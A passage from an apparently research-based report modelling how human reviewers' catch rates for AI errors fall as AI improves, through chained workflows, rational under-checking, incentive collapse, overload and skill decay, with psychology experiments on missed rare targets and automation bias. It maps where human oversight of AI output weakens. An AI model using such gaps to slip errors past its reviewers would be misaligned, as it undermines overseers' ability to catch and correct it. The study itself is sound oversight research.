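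In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans says the prediction holds only if the quality of human work depends on attention, and he lists whether freed attention improves quality as a question to ask about any occupation. There is little direct evidence on this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites payroll-linked data on 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces, where AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after adoption. These data don't support the prediction about pay, though they concern early chatbots. They don't test the prediction about quality because, as Gans notes, a job can change a great deal with little change in payroll records.

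### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model whole sectors and economies. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is less than one. This elasticity measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With a finite number of tasks, their production function is

Y = Z × (Σ αi × Yi^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Yi is the amount of task i that gets done, αi is its weight, and Z is general productivity.

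With two tasks, σ = 1/2, and Z and both weights set to one, output is 1/(1/Y1 + 1/Y2). Two units of each task give an output of 1. If a machine raises the first task to 200 units, output rises to only 1.98, and no further improvement in that task can raise output above 2, the amount of the weaker task. When output is a product of qualities, the elasticity is one, and a hundredfold improvement in one factor raises output a hundredfold however poor the other factor is.

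The two models also treat small shortfalls differently. Under the series rule, ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time all succeed only about 60% of the time. In the weak-link case where the elasticity is zero, output depends only on the worst task, so ten tasks at 95% of their full level give 95% of full output. The saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link therefore overstates the reliability of a long series of unreliable steps.

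In Jones and Tonetti's model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task. Firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper, so a human weak link lasts only until then. In the March version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti find that machines' task-level productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. The January version put the gap at five points or more, and both versions are preliminary. In the January version, they relied on ChatGPT's answers for the share of tasks that firms had automated.

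Lecture slides by Autor (2026), *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, give the model's formula for the gain from making one task infinitely productive. If the task accounts for a share c of costs, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2% of GDP, so with σ = 1/2, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. The remaining tasks are a throughput constraint in this report's terms, because too little of them gets done to allow more growth, even if they are all done well.

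Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the dangers, because damaging a single link can do great harm. For example, a bad actor could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. This is a good reason to worry about the most vulnerable link, which need not be a human check.

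### Chains of AI steps

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) ask which steps a firm will give to AI and where people will check the results. A person can do a step by hand, or let AI do it and check the output. The firm can also join adjacent AI steps into a chain and have someone check only the final output. For example, a data scientist might let AI find the data, analyse it and draft a report, and then check only the report. Stripe's coding agents work similarly, except that automated tests also check the code before an engineer sees it.

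If the final output is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain until it is right. When each round of prompting and checking takes time t, and the AI's success rates at the steps are r1 to rn, the expected human time is t / (r1 × r2 × ... × rn). Longer chains need more attempts but no extra checkpoints. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, here labelled A, B and C:

| Step | Time to do it by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's success rate |
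|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| C | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Considered separately, steps A and B take less human time by hand. With AI, step A would take 25/0.95, or 26.3, units instead of 25, and step B would take 11.7 instead of 6. Only step C is faster with AI, at 4.4 units, so using the faster method for each step takes 25 + 6 + 4.4, or 35.4, units in total. If AI does all three steps and the person checks only at the end of C, the expected time is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. The firm therefore gives AI all three steps, even though A and B are each faster by hand when considered separately and AI usually gets B wrong.

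The person used to do two steps and check a third, but now sees only the final result. Demirer and colleagues prove that making AI more reliable at a step or its immediate neighbours never returns that step to a person, as long as the rest of the workflow stays the same. AI can add human checks early in its spread, because an AI step that stands alone needs its own check. As chains of AI steps lengthen, the checks become fewer and come later.

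The order of the steps also matters. In another of their examples, a workflow has two steps that are fairly easy for AI and two that are hard. If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI, and the work takes 28 units of time. If the easy steps are next to each other, the firm chains them and the time falls to about 24 units.

A small improvement in AI can abruptly remove a human step. In a two-step example, the firm stops doing the harder step by hand and chains it once the AI's success rate on that step reaches only about 42%. When firms can also redesign jobs, they may hire a single, potentially less skilled worker as the checker, who needs only the skill to verify the end of the chain. That would save money in the model, but the company could lose the expertise that Bainbridge thought operators needed.

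All of these savings depend on perfect checking. Failed attempts take up time in the model, but none of them escapes. In the three-step example, 74% of the chain's attempts are wrong when they reach the person, compared with 10% when AI does only step C. Suppose the reviewer catches 95% of wrong attempts and never rejects a right one. With retries, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

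q(1 − s) / (1 − qs),

which is 12.7% for the chain. If people did steps A and B perfectly and AI did only C, it would be 0.6%. The share for the chain is much higher than q(1 − s), or 3.7%, because every retry gives the reviewer another chance to accept a wrong result. These misses would even look like an efficiency gain. Expected human time falls from 15.6 units to 13.6, since the reviewer accepts some bad results instead of asking for another attempt.

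Demirer and colleagues also assume that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step alone. They argue that people would still have an incentive to chain steps if each one added some checking time, as long as it added less time than doing the step separately would take. But a person who reads a well-written report may not notice that the AI fetched the wrong data, so reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors as chains grow, even if they work just as hard.

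The test of the model used O\*NET, a database that divides more than 850 US occupations into about 18,000 tasks, along with records of which tasks people used Anthropic's Claude for. A language model put each occupation's tasks in order. The test also used 525 groups of business processes whose steps practitioners had already put in order.

AI-executed steps did cluster. The average run of consecutive AI steps was 1.45 in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than in randomly shuffled data. With controls for the type of occupation or work, a task was four to six percentage points more likely to be AI-executed if the task immediately before or after it was. Tasks two places away made no detectable difference. Business processes whose AI-suitable steps were more scattered used less AI, but the researchers found no clear effect of this kind in the occupations.

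The researchers describe these results as associations. Averages this low mean most runs were only one step long. The tests also count a step as AI-executed whether or not a person checked it, so they do not show whether human checks became fewer or moved to the end, which is the part of the model that matters most for review.

### From output to harm

In Kremer's model, the worst possible product is worth nothing. But a wrong drug dose or a faulty payment system can do much more damage than a missing one, and the models have no term for that damage. Workers also count as equivalent in these models if their average quality is the same. A quality of 0.95 can describe someone who ruins one product in twenty or someone who takes 5% off the value of every product. A firm concerned only with expected output would have no reason to prefer either, but the first may be far more dangerous.

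In O-ring models, better machines make the remaining human work more valuable. This also holds for harm when the person performs a production step. But when the person reviews the agent's work, a better agent makes that review less valuable because it leaves fewer errors to catch. The company with the worst agent therefore gains the most from an excellent reviewer, whereas Kremer's firms pair the best workers with each other. A company that follows its own incentives may spend less on review as its AI improves, which can be reasonable if the remaining errors are not too harmful.

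The chain model's conclusion about where people check needs fewer extra assumptions, because it follows from the firm's aim of saving human time. It matters for concentration because a single late check is the last chance to catch errors from every earlier step. But a firm that had to pay for errors that the checks miss might keep more checks than the model predicts.

The focus effect depends the most on other conditions. Suppose an engineer spends eight hours writing code and two hours reviewing four changes, or half an hour on each. If AI takes over the writing and the engineer spends all ten hours reviewing four changes, each gets two and a half hours. If the AI produces 40 changes, each gets only fifteen minutes. Review time per change rises only if the number of changes grows less than fivefold and the company doesn't use the freed hours for something else.

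*The Last Human Gate* (2026), which studies the automation of governance reviews, notes that an organisation may use the freed capacity to take on more projects or assign it elsewhere. Workers may also have their own preferences about how to use it. In Gans's model in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, firms can pay for a minimum amount of time on each task but cannot stop workers from adding time to the tasks they enjoy. For example, a software engineer might use AI to save time on documentation and routine debugging, then spend that time refining a favourite tool. Even workers who weigh the trade-offs sensibly may delegate without enough checking, according to *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026). Field data are needed to establish whether software firms have moved labour to review.

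More time per item may still not be enough if the items get harder. *The Last Human Gate* warns that success on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases take more work than average. If each change in the engineer's queue now takes twice as long to judge, the number of changes can grow only two and a half times before review becomes less thorough than before.

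## Models of how closely a reviewer checks

Reviewers who have more time for each item may not use it. The catch rate s depends on how long reviewers look, what they gain by looking, how much other work is waiting and how skilled they are. A better AI can change all of these. Most models of these effects predict that s falls as the AI's error rate q falls, but they differ on whether more errors get through.

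### Checking for as long as it pays

In *Counting the Bandages*, Solomon Lijo treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, a reviewer who looks for t minutes finds it with probability

s = 1 − e^(−t/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The formula comes from search theory and describes someone who looks steadily with no clue to where the error is. An error costs d minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and h minutes to deal with later if it escapes. The reviewer chooses t to minimise the total expected time,

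t + qsd + q(1 − s)h.

After t minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error the reviewer has not found is q × e^(−t/κ). If there is one, another minute of looking finds it with probability of about 1/κ and saves h − d minutes. The extra minute is worth spending until the chance of an undiscovered error has dropped to

q0 = κ / (h − d),

which takes κ × ln(q/q0) minutes. Whatever the reviewer has not found by then escapes, so the escape rate is q0. The AI's error rate q does not appear in it. If q is below q0 from the start, checking costs more time than it saves, and the reviewer should approve the draft unread.

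In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it escapes review, so q0 is 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

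When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer's miss rate rises from 8.5% to 85%, which exactly cancels the improvement. The better AI saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft but does not reduce harm. The reviewer's checking degrades, in that they catch a smaller share of errors, even though they are neither bored nor careless and are making the best use of their time.

The binding constraint is also different in Lijo's model. If the catch rate is fixed, halving the agent's errors reduces escapes as much as halving the reviewer's misses. In Lijo's model, while q stays above q0, halving the agent's errors does not reduce escapes, but halving the time needed to find an error cuts them by half, to 0.42%. Tools that make work easier to check, such as links to sources, would therefore improve safety more than a better AI would. Once q is below q0, only a better AI helps, because nobody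 is checking.

The very low catch rates in the table come from moderate stakes. If a missed error did 10,000 hours' worth of damage instead of ten, the reviewer would spend 47 minutes on each draft from an AI with a 10% error rate and 35 minutes if the error rate were 1%, and would catch more than 99.9% of errors in both cases. Under this model, a better AI should make reviewers of trivial work stop checking long before it affects reviewers of dangerous work, as long as those reviewers take the danger fully into account.

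Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people reduced their effort when they saw confident AI predictions. The model predicts this if people take confidence as a sign of a low error rate, but the finding does not show that they reduced their effort by the right amount. The change may also be more abrupt than in Lijo's table. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, tiny differences in workers' ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour, so an average catch rate could come from a mix of reviewers who check carefully and others who hardly check.

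### Too much trust, and other departures from the model

A reviewer who overestimates the AI's accuracy will check too little. Suppose the true error rate is 10% and the reviewer believes it is 1%. They check for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. This saves about 12 minutes of checking and repairs per draft, but the extra escaped errors add about 46 minutes, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. In general, a reviewer who believes the error rate is 1/m of its true value loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, provided they still do some checking.

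Mistrust does much less harm than trusting too much. A reviewer who thinks the AI makes ten times as many errors as it does wastes only about 7 minutes per draft, because the extra checking catches some errors. A company that measured only speed would reward the reviewer who trusts too much. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also models workers who misjudge an AI's capability, and finds that their misperception helps determine whether a better AI improves joint performance.

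Lijo's exact results rest on five assumptions:

- A draft contains at most one error that matters.
- The search formula describes how reviewers find errors.
- Repairs always work.
- Reviewers minimise total time, including the time that escaped errors cost other people.
- Reviewers decide in advance how long to look, and keep reading for that long even after they find an error.

If reviewers stop at the first error instead, the escape rate rises slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60% when the AI's error rate is 30% to 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%. When Lijo tried search formulas in which finding an error gets harder or easier the longer the reviewer looks, the logarithmic rule failed and the escape rate drifted. The result about trust was more robust. In all 12 comparisons, reviewers who trusted the AI too much were at least as fast and let at least as many errors through.

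The search formula also treats every error as equally hard to find. If a better AI stops making the obvious errors, the remaining ones may take longer to find. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 5% but κ doubles to 10 minutes. The threshold q0 then also doubles, to 1.7%. The reviewer spends 10.8 minutes on each draft, nearly as long as before, and lets through twice as many errors.

The assumption that reviewers count losses to other people is probably the least realistic. If the reviewer in the example cares about only a tenth of the 600 minutes, the threshold rises to 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. They will then never check an AI with a 9% error rate, so all its errors will escape. An employer can try to correct this by paying reviewers for accuracy.

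### The price of vigilance

The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When an AI rarely makes errors, a reviewer who does nothing looks almost as good as a diligent one. An employer who cannot observe effort must therefore offer much more money to make diligence worthwhile. Even if a person and an AI working together would produce the best results, a rational employer may delay adopting the AI, rely on it without review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

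Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In a simple case, suppose that catching a share s of the errors costs a reviewer effort worth s²/2 in money, and that the employer pays a bonus b for each correct final result. A reviewer who does nothing still earns the bonus on the 1 − q of items that the AI gets right. Checking adds only bqs to expected pay, so the reviewer's best catch rate is s = bq.

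To get the reviewer to catch 80% of errors, the employer must offer a bonus of 8 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and a bonus of 80 when it is wrong 1% of the time. The reviewer's effort costs them 0.32 in both cases, but the employer pays about 7.8 per item in the first case and about 80 in the second. Nearly all of that money rewards the reviewer for results the AI would have got right anyway.

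Yin and colleagues first prove that under any linear payment scheme, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/q to sustain a given level of effort from risk-neutral reviewers. Their second theorem covers every scheme that depends only on whether final results are correct and never pays less for more correct results. These schemes include bonuses for high overall accuracy, random spot checks and payment for agreeing with other reviewers. For risk-neutral reviewers, expected pay must still grow at least in proportion to ln(1/q). This minimum grows much more slowly, because each tenfold improvement in the AI adds a fixed amount to it instead of multiplying it by ten, but it still has no upper limit as errors vanish.

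The theorems concern the cost of maintaining a given level of effort, but an employer may no longer want that effort when errors are rare. In the example, at an error rate of 10%, review that catches 80% of errors pays for itself if each missed error does more than about 98 units of damage. At an error rate of 1%, the threshold is about 10,000 units, a hundred times as high, because pay is ten times higher and the reviewer catches a tenth as many errors. The paradox therefore matters most where errors are very rare and very harmful.

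If the employer keeps the bonus fixed instead, a better AI can make the final results worse. With a bonus of 5, the reviewer catches every error when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, but only half when it is wrong 10% of the time, so the escape rate rises from zero to 5%. It then falls slowly, to 3.75% when the AI is wrong 5% of the time. Lijo's reviewer caught so much in the first minutes of checking that the escape rate stayed constant. Here the reviewer eases off more sharply, because each additional bit of diligence takes more effort than the last.

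Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model in which more accurate algorithms can lead to worse joint performance because people put in less effort. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models an AI that sometimes fails. Making the AI more proficient when it works, without making it fail less often, can reduce average productivity because people put in less effort and that loss outweighs the direct gain.

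The theorems depend heavily on the assumption that pay cannot be negative. Suppose the employer could fine the reviewer 80 for each escaped error and pay a flat fee. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer would still choose to catch 80% of errors and would expect to pay 0.16 in fines per item, so a fee of 0.48 would cover both the fines and the effort. But few people could afford to risk a fine more than 160 times their fee, and the employer would have to discover the escaped errors to impose it. The threat of losing a job or a professional licence may work somewhat like such a fine.

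The theorems also assume that reviewers care only about money and effort, which leaves out pride, conscience and loyalty to colleagues. They therefore fit people who label data for money better than they fit salaried engineers or doctors. They do not establish the Wharton account's claim that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

Two changes avoid the problem without fines. Yin and colleagues propose adding tasks on which the AI is deliberately wrong and paying a bonus for catching those errors, so that the reward no longer depends on q. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends an AI whose weaknesses people can predict. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time overall, but all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the items, where it is wrong 10% of the time. The employer can then offer the bonus of 8 on those items alone and get the same catch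 rate at an average cost of less than 0.8 per item instead of 80. The predictability of an AI's errors may therefore matter more than their number.

### More work than time

Reviewers who want to check carefully may lack the time. This happens when the items need more reviewer time than is available, which violates Naito's capacity condition, V × L ≤ C.

In Lijo's example, a reviewer of an AI with a 10% error rate should spend 12.3 minutes checking each draft. With only six minutes per draft, the reviewer catches 70% of errors instead of 92%, and the share of drafts with an uncaught error rises from 0.85% to 3%.

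Naito's evidence for the condition comes from patent offices. When a promotion reduced the hours an examiner had for each application, the examiner searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the average patent was less likely to be valid. A promotion changes other things besides hours, and no AI was involved. But the result suggests that rushed reviewers err toward approving work they have no time to study, even though rejecting it would be safe, if unfair.

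A better AI may not reduce the time each item takes by much. Naito divides the work into deciding what kind of statement the item is, judging whether it is right, and responding to it. Only the judging is likely to take less time as accuracy improves, largely because reviewers skip some of it. Responding takes more time in total if the AI produces more work that people accept.

Hiring more reviewers only delays overload if the workload keeps growing at a compound rate. If the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. Even permanently removing 95% of the work delays it by 11.4 years. Naito intends this argument for patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit work. A software company decides how many changes its agents make, so it can avoid overload by having them make fewer.

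Errors that escape can also come back as work for the same people. In *Queue & AI*, Silvia Bartolucci and Pierpaolo Vivo model a team whose tasks arrive at random and wait their turn. The average wait before the team starts a task is

(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × ((1 + c²) / 2) × T,

where T is the average time a task takes, ρ is the fraction of the time that the team is busy, and c² measures how much task times vary (their variance divided by T²). The middle term is there because one very long task holds up everything behind it.

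Suppose a task arrives every 80 minutes on average, and doing it by hand always takes 60 minutes. The team is busy 75% of the time, and the average wait is 90 minutes. If an AI does the task instead, a person reviews it in ten minutes, but in 5% of tasks the reviewer misses an error that takes the team another 600 minutes to fix. The average time the team spends per task falls by a third, to 40 minutes, and the team is busy only 50% of the time. But the average wait rises to 234 minutes, because about one task in twenty holds up the queue for ten hours. Someone who measured only the average time per task would see a large improvement and miss the longer wait.

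In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a long queue also leads reviewers to check fewer drafts, and less thoroughly, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. If each minute of checking takes up two minutes of useful time once the delay is counted, the threshold in Lijo's example doubles, from 0.85% to 1.7%, and so does the escape rate. More escaped errors create more repair work, which makes the queue longer.

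AI can still help an overloaded team keep up, provided that review and expected repairs together take less time than doing the task by hand. In the example, a task takes 60 minutes by hand, so the team would fall behind if tasks arrived every 50 minutes. It could keep up by giving the AI more than half of the tasks, since those take an average of 40 minutes each to review and repair.

In these models, when the number of tasks stays the same, a lower error rate gives reviewers more time to check, because fewer errors mean fewer repairs and shorter queues. The catch rate falls if the better AI brings in much more work, or if the organisation responds by cutting the number of reviewers.

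### Practice and skill

Bainbridge's argument that operators lose the skills they no longer use can also be expressed mathematically. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model a worker who is less productive than the AI but has to take over when it fails. In their model, π is the probability that the AI fails, and w is the share of the work in which the firm keeps the worker actively involved. π refers to failures that people recognise, such as an outage or a case the AI cannot handle, whereas q counts errors that may go unnoticed.

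The worker loses skill when the AI does the work without them. In each period, the loss is γ(1 − w)(1 − π) times the gap between the AI's performance and the worker's, where γ is the rate of erosion. The worker gains skill by staying involved, and the gain is φwπ(1 − π) times the same gap, where φ is the rate of learning. Because of the factor π(1 − π), workers learn most from an AI that sometimes works and sometimes fails. They learn nothing useful from an AI that never works, and one that never fails gives them no practice in taking over.

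Skill stays constant when the loss equals the gain. The gap and the factor 1 − π cancel, which leaves φwπ = γ(1 − w), or

w = γ / (φπ + γ).

As the AI's failure rate π falls towards zero, the share of work w in which people must stay involved to keep their skill rises towards 100%. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, calls this the reliability paradox and gives illustrative figures. At a failure rate of 30% in software development, people would have to work on 75% of cases, and at 10% in radiology, on 92%. If the failure rate in software fell to 3% and the other values stayed the same, the share would rise to 97%.

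These percentages are not estimates of how much practice anyone needs. Bauer chose the learning and erosion rates to be roughly the right size, and the 30% comes from studies of security flaws in code from early AI assistants. Those flaws are also hidden errors, while the failures in Singh and colleagues' model are recognised.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. But a reviewer may also learn from working through correct code. If reviewers learn half as much from this as from dealing with a failure, the required share in radiology falls from 92% to 67%, and it never rises above 69% however reliable the AI becomes. If they learn just as much, the required share does not depend on the AI's reliability. Bauer thinks the most valuable quantity to measure is how much people learn from checking correct work.

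The model also leaves out training outside the job, such as work on a simulator. It assumes that a worker who is at least as good as the AI never loses any skill, which is hard to believe of someone who has stopped practising. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites research showing that unused skills decay, and that skills which depend on thinking and accuracy decay faster than physical ones. A reviewer's work depends almost entirely on the skills that decay faster.

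A firm may have little reason to provide the practice. In Singh and colleagues' model, if workers cannot move to another employer, the firm involves them less as it expects the AI to become more reliable, because it will seldom need them to take over. Workers then need more practice to maintain their skills, but the firm wants to pay for less. Competition for staff can change this, since workers may prefer jobs that build their skills.

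In Gan and Gan's model, people check work with an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable, and the organisation decides how much to spend on keeping its people skilled. In a numerical example, an organisation with a mediocre checker catches 86.8% of errors when the checker is working and 75% when it first fails. An organisation with an excellent checker catches 99.3% when the checker is working but only 21.5% when it first fails, because its people have stopped routine practice.

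The second organisation may still be safer on average. If detection stayed at those levels throughout each failure, the excellent checker would have to be unavailable about 19% of the time before the second organisation caught fewer errors overall than the first. In the example, people also start to rebuild their skill at once, which shrinks the gap from more than 50 percentage points to six within ten periods. The danger is greatest if the worst errors arrive at the start of a failure, for example because an attacker caused it. Training that begins only then comes too late. If new training takes four periods to have an effect and people lose 10% of their skill in each period, they need to start with 37% more skill than the minimum.

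### Measurements that could decide between them

The focus effect (the gain from having more time for fewer tasks) and the capacity condition both rely on a link between time and quality. They imply that the catch rate should rise and fall with the minutes available per item. An organisation can track those minutes by dividing its reviewers' hours by the number of items they receive.

But reviewers do not always use all the time they have. Lijo's model predicts that even with unlimited time, they will spend less of it checking a better AI's work. An experimenter could test this by varying the AI's error rate and the time allowed separately. If reviewers lack time, allowing more should raise the catch rate even when errors are rare. If they stop once further checking isn't worth the time, they will leave the extra time unused. Lijo's model also predicts that checking time will fall by the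 same number of minutes with each tenfold fall in the error rate, and that the escape rate will stay constant among reviewers who know the true error rate. Asking reviewers to estimate the error rate would help show whether they are sensibly checking less or trusting the AI too much.

Incentives should have a quick effect. If reviewers catch more errors as soon as they have more to gain or lose, with the same AI and the same time, they already had the ability. Lost skill would not return so quickly, and would show up as a low catch rate even among reviewers with plenty of time, good pay and a warning that errors are common. To detect it, an organisation would have to test the same people without AI before it introduces the system and again months or years later, and record how much they practised in between. Gan and Gan propose a study of this kind.

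All these tests need catch rates for errors of similar difficulty, and these rates are hard to measure when errors are rare. If an AI gets 1% of items wrong, 1,000 items contain only about ten errors. A reviewer who catches eight of them could have a true catch rate from about 44% to 97%. Adding known errors to the work makes the measurement more precise but also raises the error rate that reviewers face. If an experimenter added errors to 5% of the drafts in Lijo's example, and reviewers took them as seriously as real ones, the best checking time would rise from less than a minute to nearly ten minutes. The test would then overstate how carefully those reviewers normally check.

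## Experiments on people and AI systems as checkers

For decades, psychologists have measured how many rare targets people find in pictures. More recently, researchers have planted errors in a machine's output and asked radiologists, physicians, programmers or an AI reviewer to judge it. The checkers missed many of these errors. Few of the experiments tested whether they would miss more if the machine were better.

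### Rare targets

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in an artificial baggage-screening task, and varied how often a tool appeared. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

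The share of pictures with a target corresponds to q, and the share of targets found corresponds to s, so the results can be converted into escape rates.

| Pictures with a target (q) | Targets missed (1 − s) | Pictures with a missed target, q(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3% |

The miss rate rose about fourfold, but targets became fifty times rarer, so people missed targets in far fewer pictures. If an AI's errors behaved like these targets, a better AI would make its reviewers less reliable but the pipeline safer.

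Later experiments found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and cancers on mammograms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% or fewer of the pictures contain one.

People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who often find errors in an AI's work might therefore still overlook a kind of error they almost never see. The players had no real stake in the outcome, though, and some of the rarest items may have been harder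 to recognise.

Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers. The most realistic of these is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed 12%. The cases were the same, so the difference was not due to some cancers being harder to see. But the second reading was a test rather than ordinary work, which may also have made the radiologists more careful.

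### Sensitivity and the threshold for reporting

A searcher who misses more targets may have become worse at telling targets from distractions, or may want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two by combining the catch rate s with the false-alarm rate f:

sensitivity = z(s) − z(f)

threshold = −(z(s) + z(f)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If sensitivity falls, then misses, false alarms, or both rise. If the threshold becomes stricter but sensitivity stays the same, misses rise and false alarms fall.

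Suppose a searcher reports 89% of targets and raises a false alarm on 11% of the empty pictures. That gives a sensitivity of 2.5 and a threshold of zero. If the threshold rises to 0.75, the searcher reports 69% of targets and raises false alarms on 2% of the empty pictures. In 1,000 pictures with ten targets, the stricter threshold misses two more targets and avoids about 80 false alarms. The stricter threshold is better unless a missed target does more than about 40 times as much harm as a false alarm.

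The experiments mostly show that people set a stricter threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition in which 1% to 30% of the pictures had a target and one in which 40% to 60% did. When targets were rarer, the threshold was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.1. Sensitivity was lower by 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, so there may have been no loss. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

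The true shift in the threshold is probably smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the rest lacked the necessary data. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of pictures and few had them in less than 1%, so there is least evidence for error rates as low as those of a very good AI.

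A shifted threshold is less of a problem for human review than lost sensitivity, because the searcher can still recognise the target. Warnings or rewards might then restore the catch rate quickly, though with more false alarms. These experiments do not test Bainbridge's concern that skills fade over months or years without practice.

Rarity shifted searchers' thresholds by about one standard deviation more when they learned after every picture whether they had been right than when they got no feedback. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that an empty picture was empty, so searchers probably learn to expect no target. Reviewers of AI work seldom find out promptly whether an approval was right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect on them. In some related tasks, people who sort items one at a time without feedback instead widen their idea of what counts as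 a target when real ones become scarce. A code reviewer who did this would start rejecting changes over trivial faults.

Other researchers put more weight on lapses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that searchers can get into the habit of answering "absent" and then respond too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses to mind wandering when targets were rare.

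Lapses alone fit the pooled results less well. Suppose the searcher in the example stops looking in a fifth of the pictures and answers "absent" for all of them. The catch rate falls from 89% to 72%, false alarms fall from 11% to 8%, and the measured threshold becomes stricter. But measured sensitivity also falls, from 2.5 to about 1.9, and the pooled results show no consistent fall in sensitivity. If lapses do cause most misses, though, a warning that errors are common may help less than shorter sessions.

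### A machine that works steadily

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which, unlike in the search experiments, a machine did the work first. In them, 40 people used a simple flight simulator in which an automated system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. In one experiment, they also had to steer and manage the fuel by hand. For some people, the system always detected the same share of malfunctions, either about 56% or about 88%. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

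When participants had other tasks, those whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, and the system's reliability made no difference.

People therefore seem to shift their attention to other tasks when a machine's reliability stays constant. Like the participants, most code reviewers and doctors have other work to do. But the experiment's main result is about constant and changing reliability, and it does not establish that people catch a smaller share of failures when the machine is more reliable. Even at its more reliable setting, the machine missed one malfunction in eight, and the sessions lasted only half an hour.

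### Wrong advice to doctors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, despite evidence against it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that was presented as an AI's but chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

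Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were correct more than twice as often when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% with right suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones.

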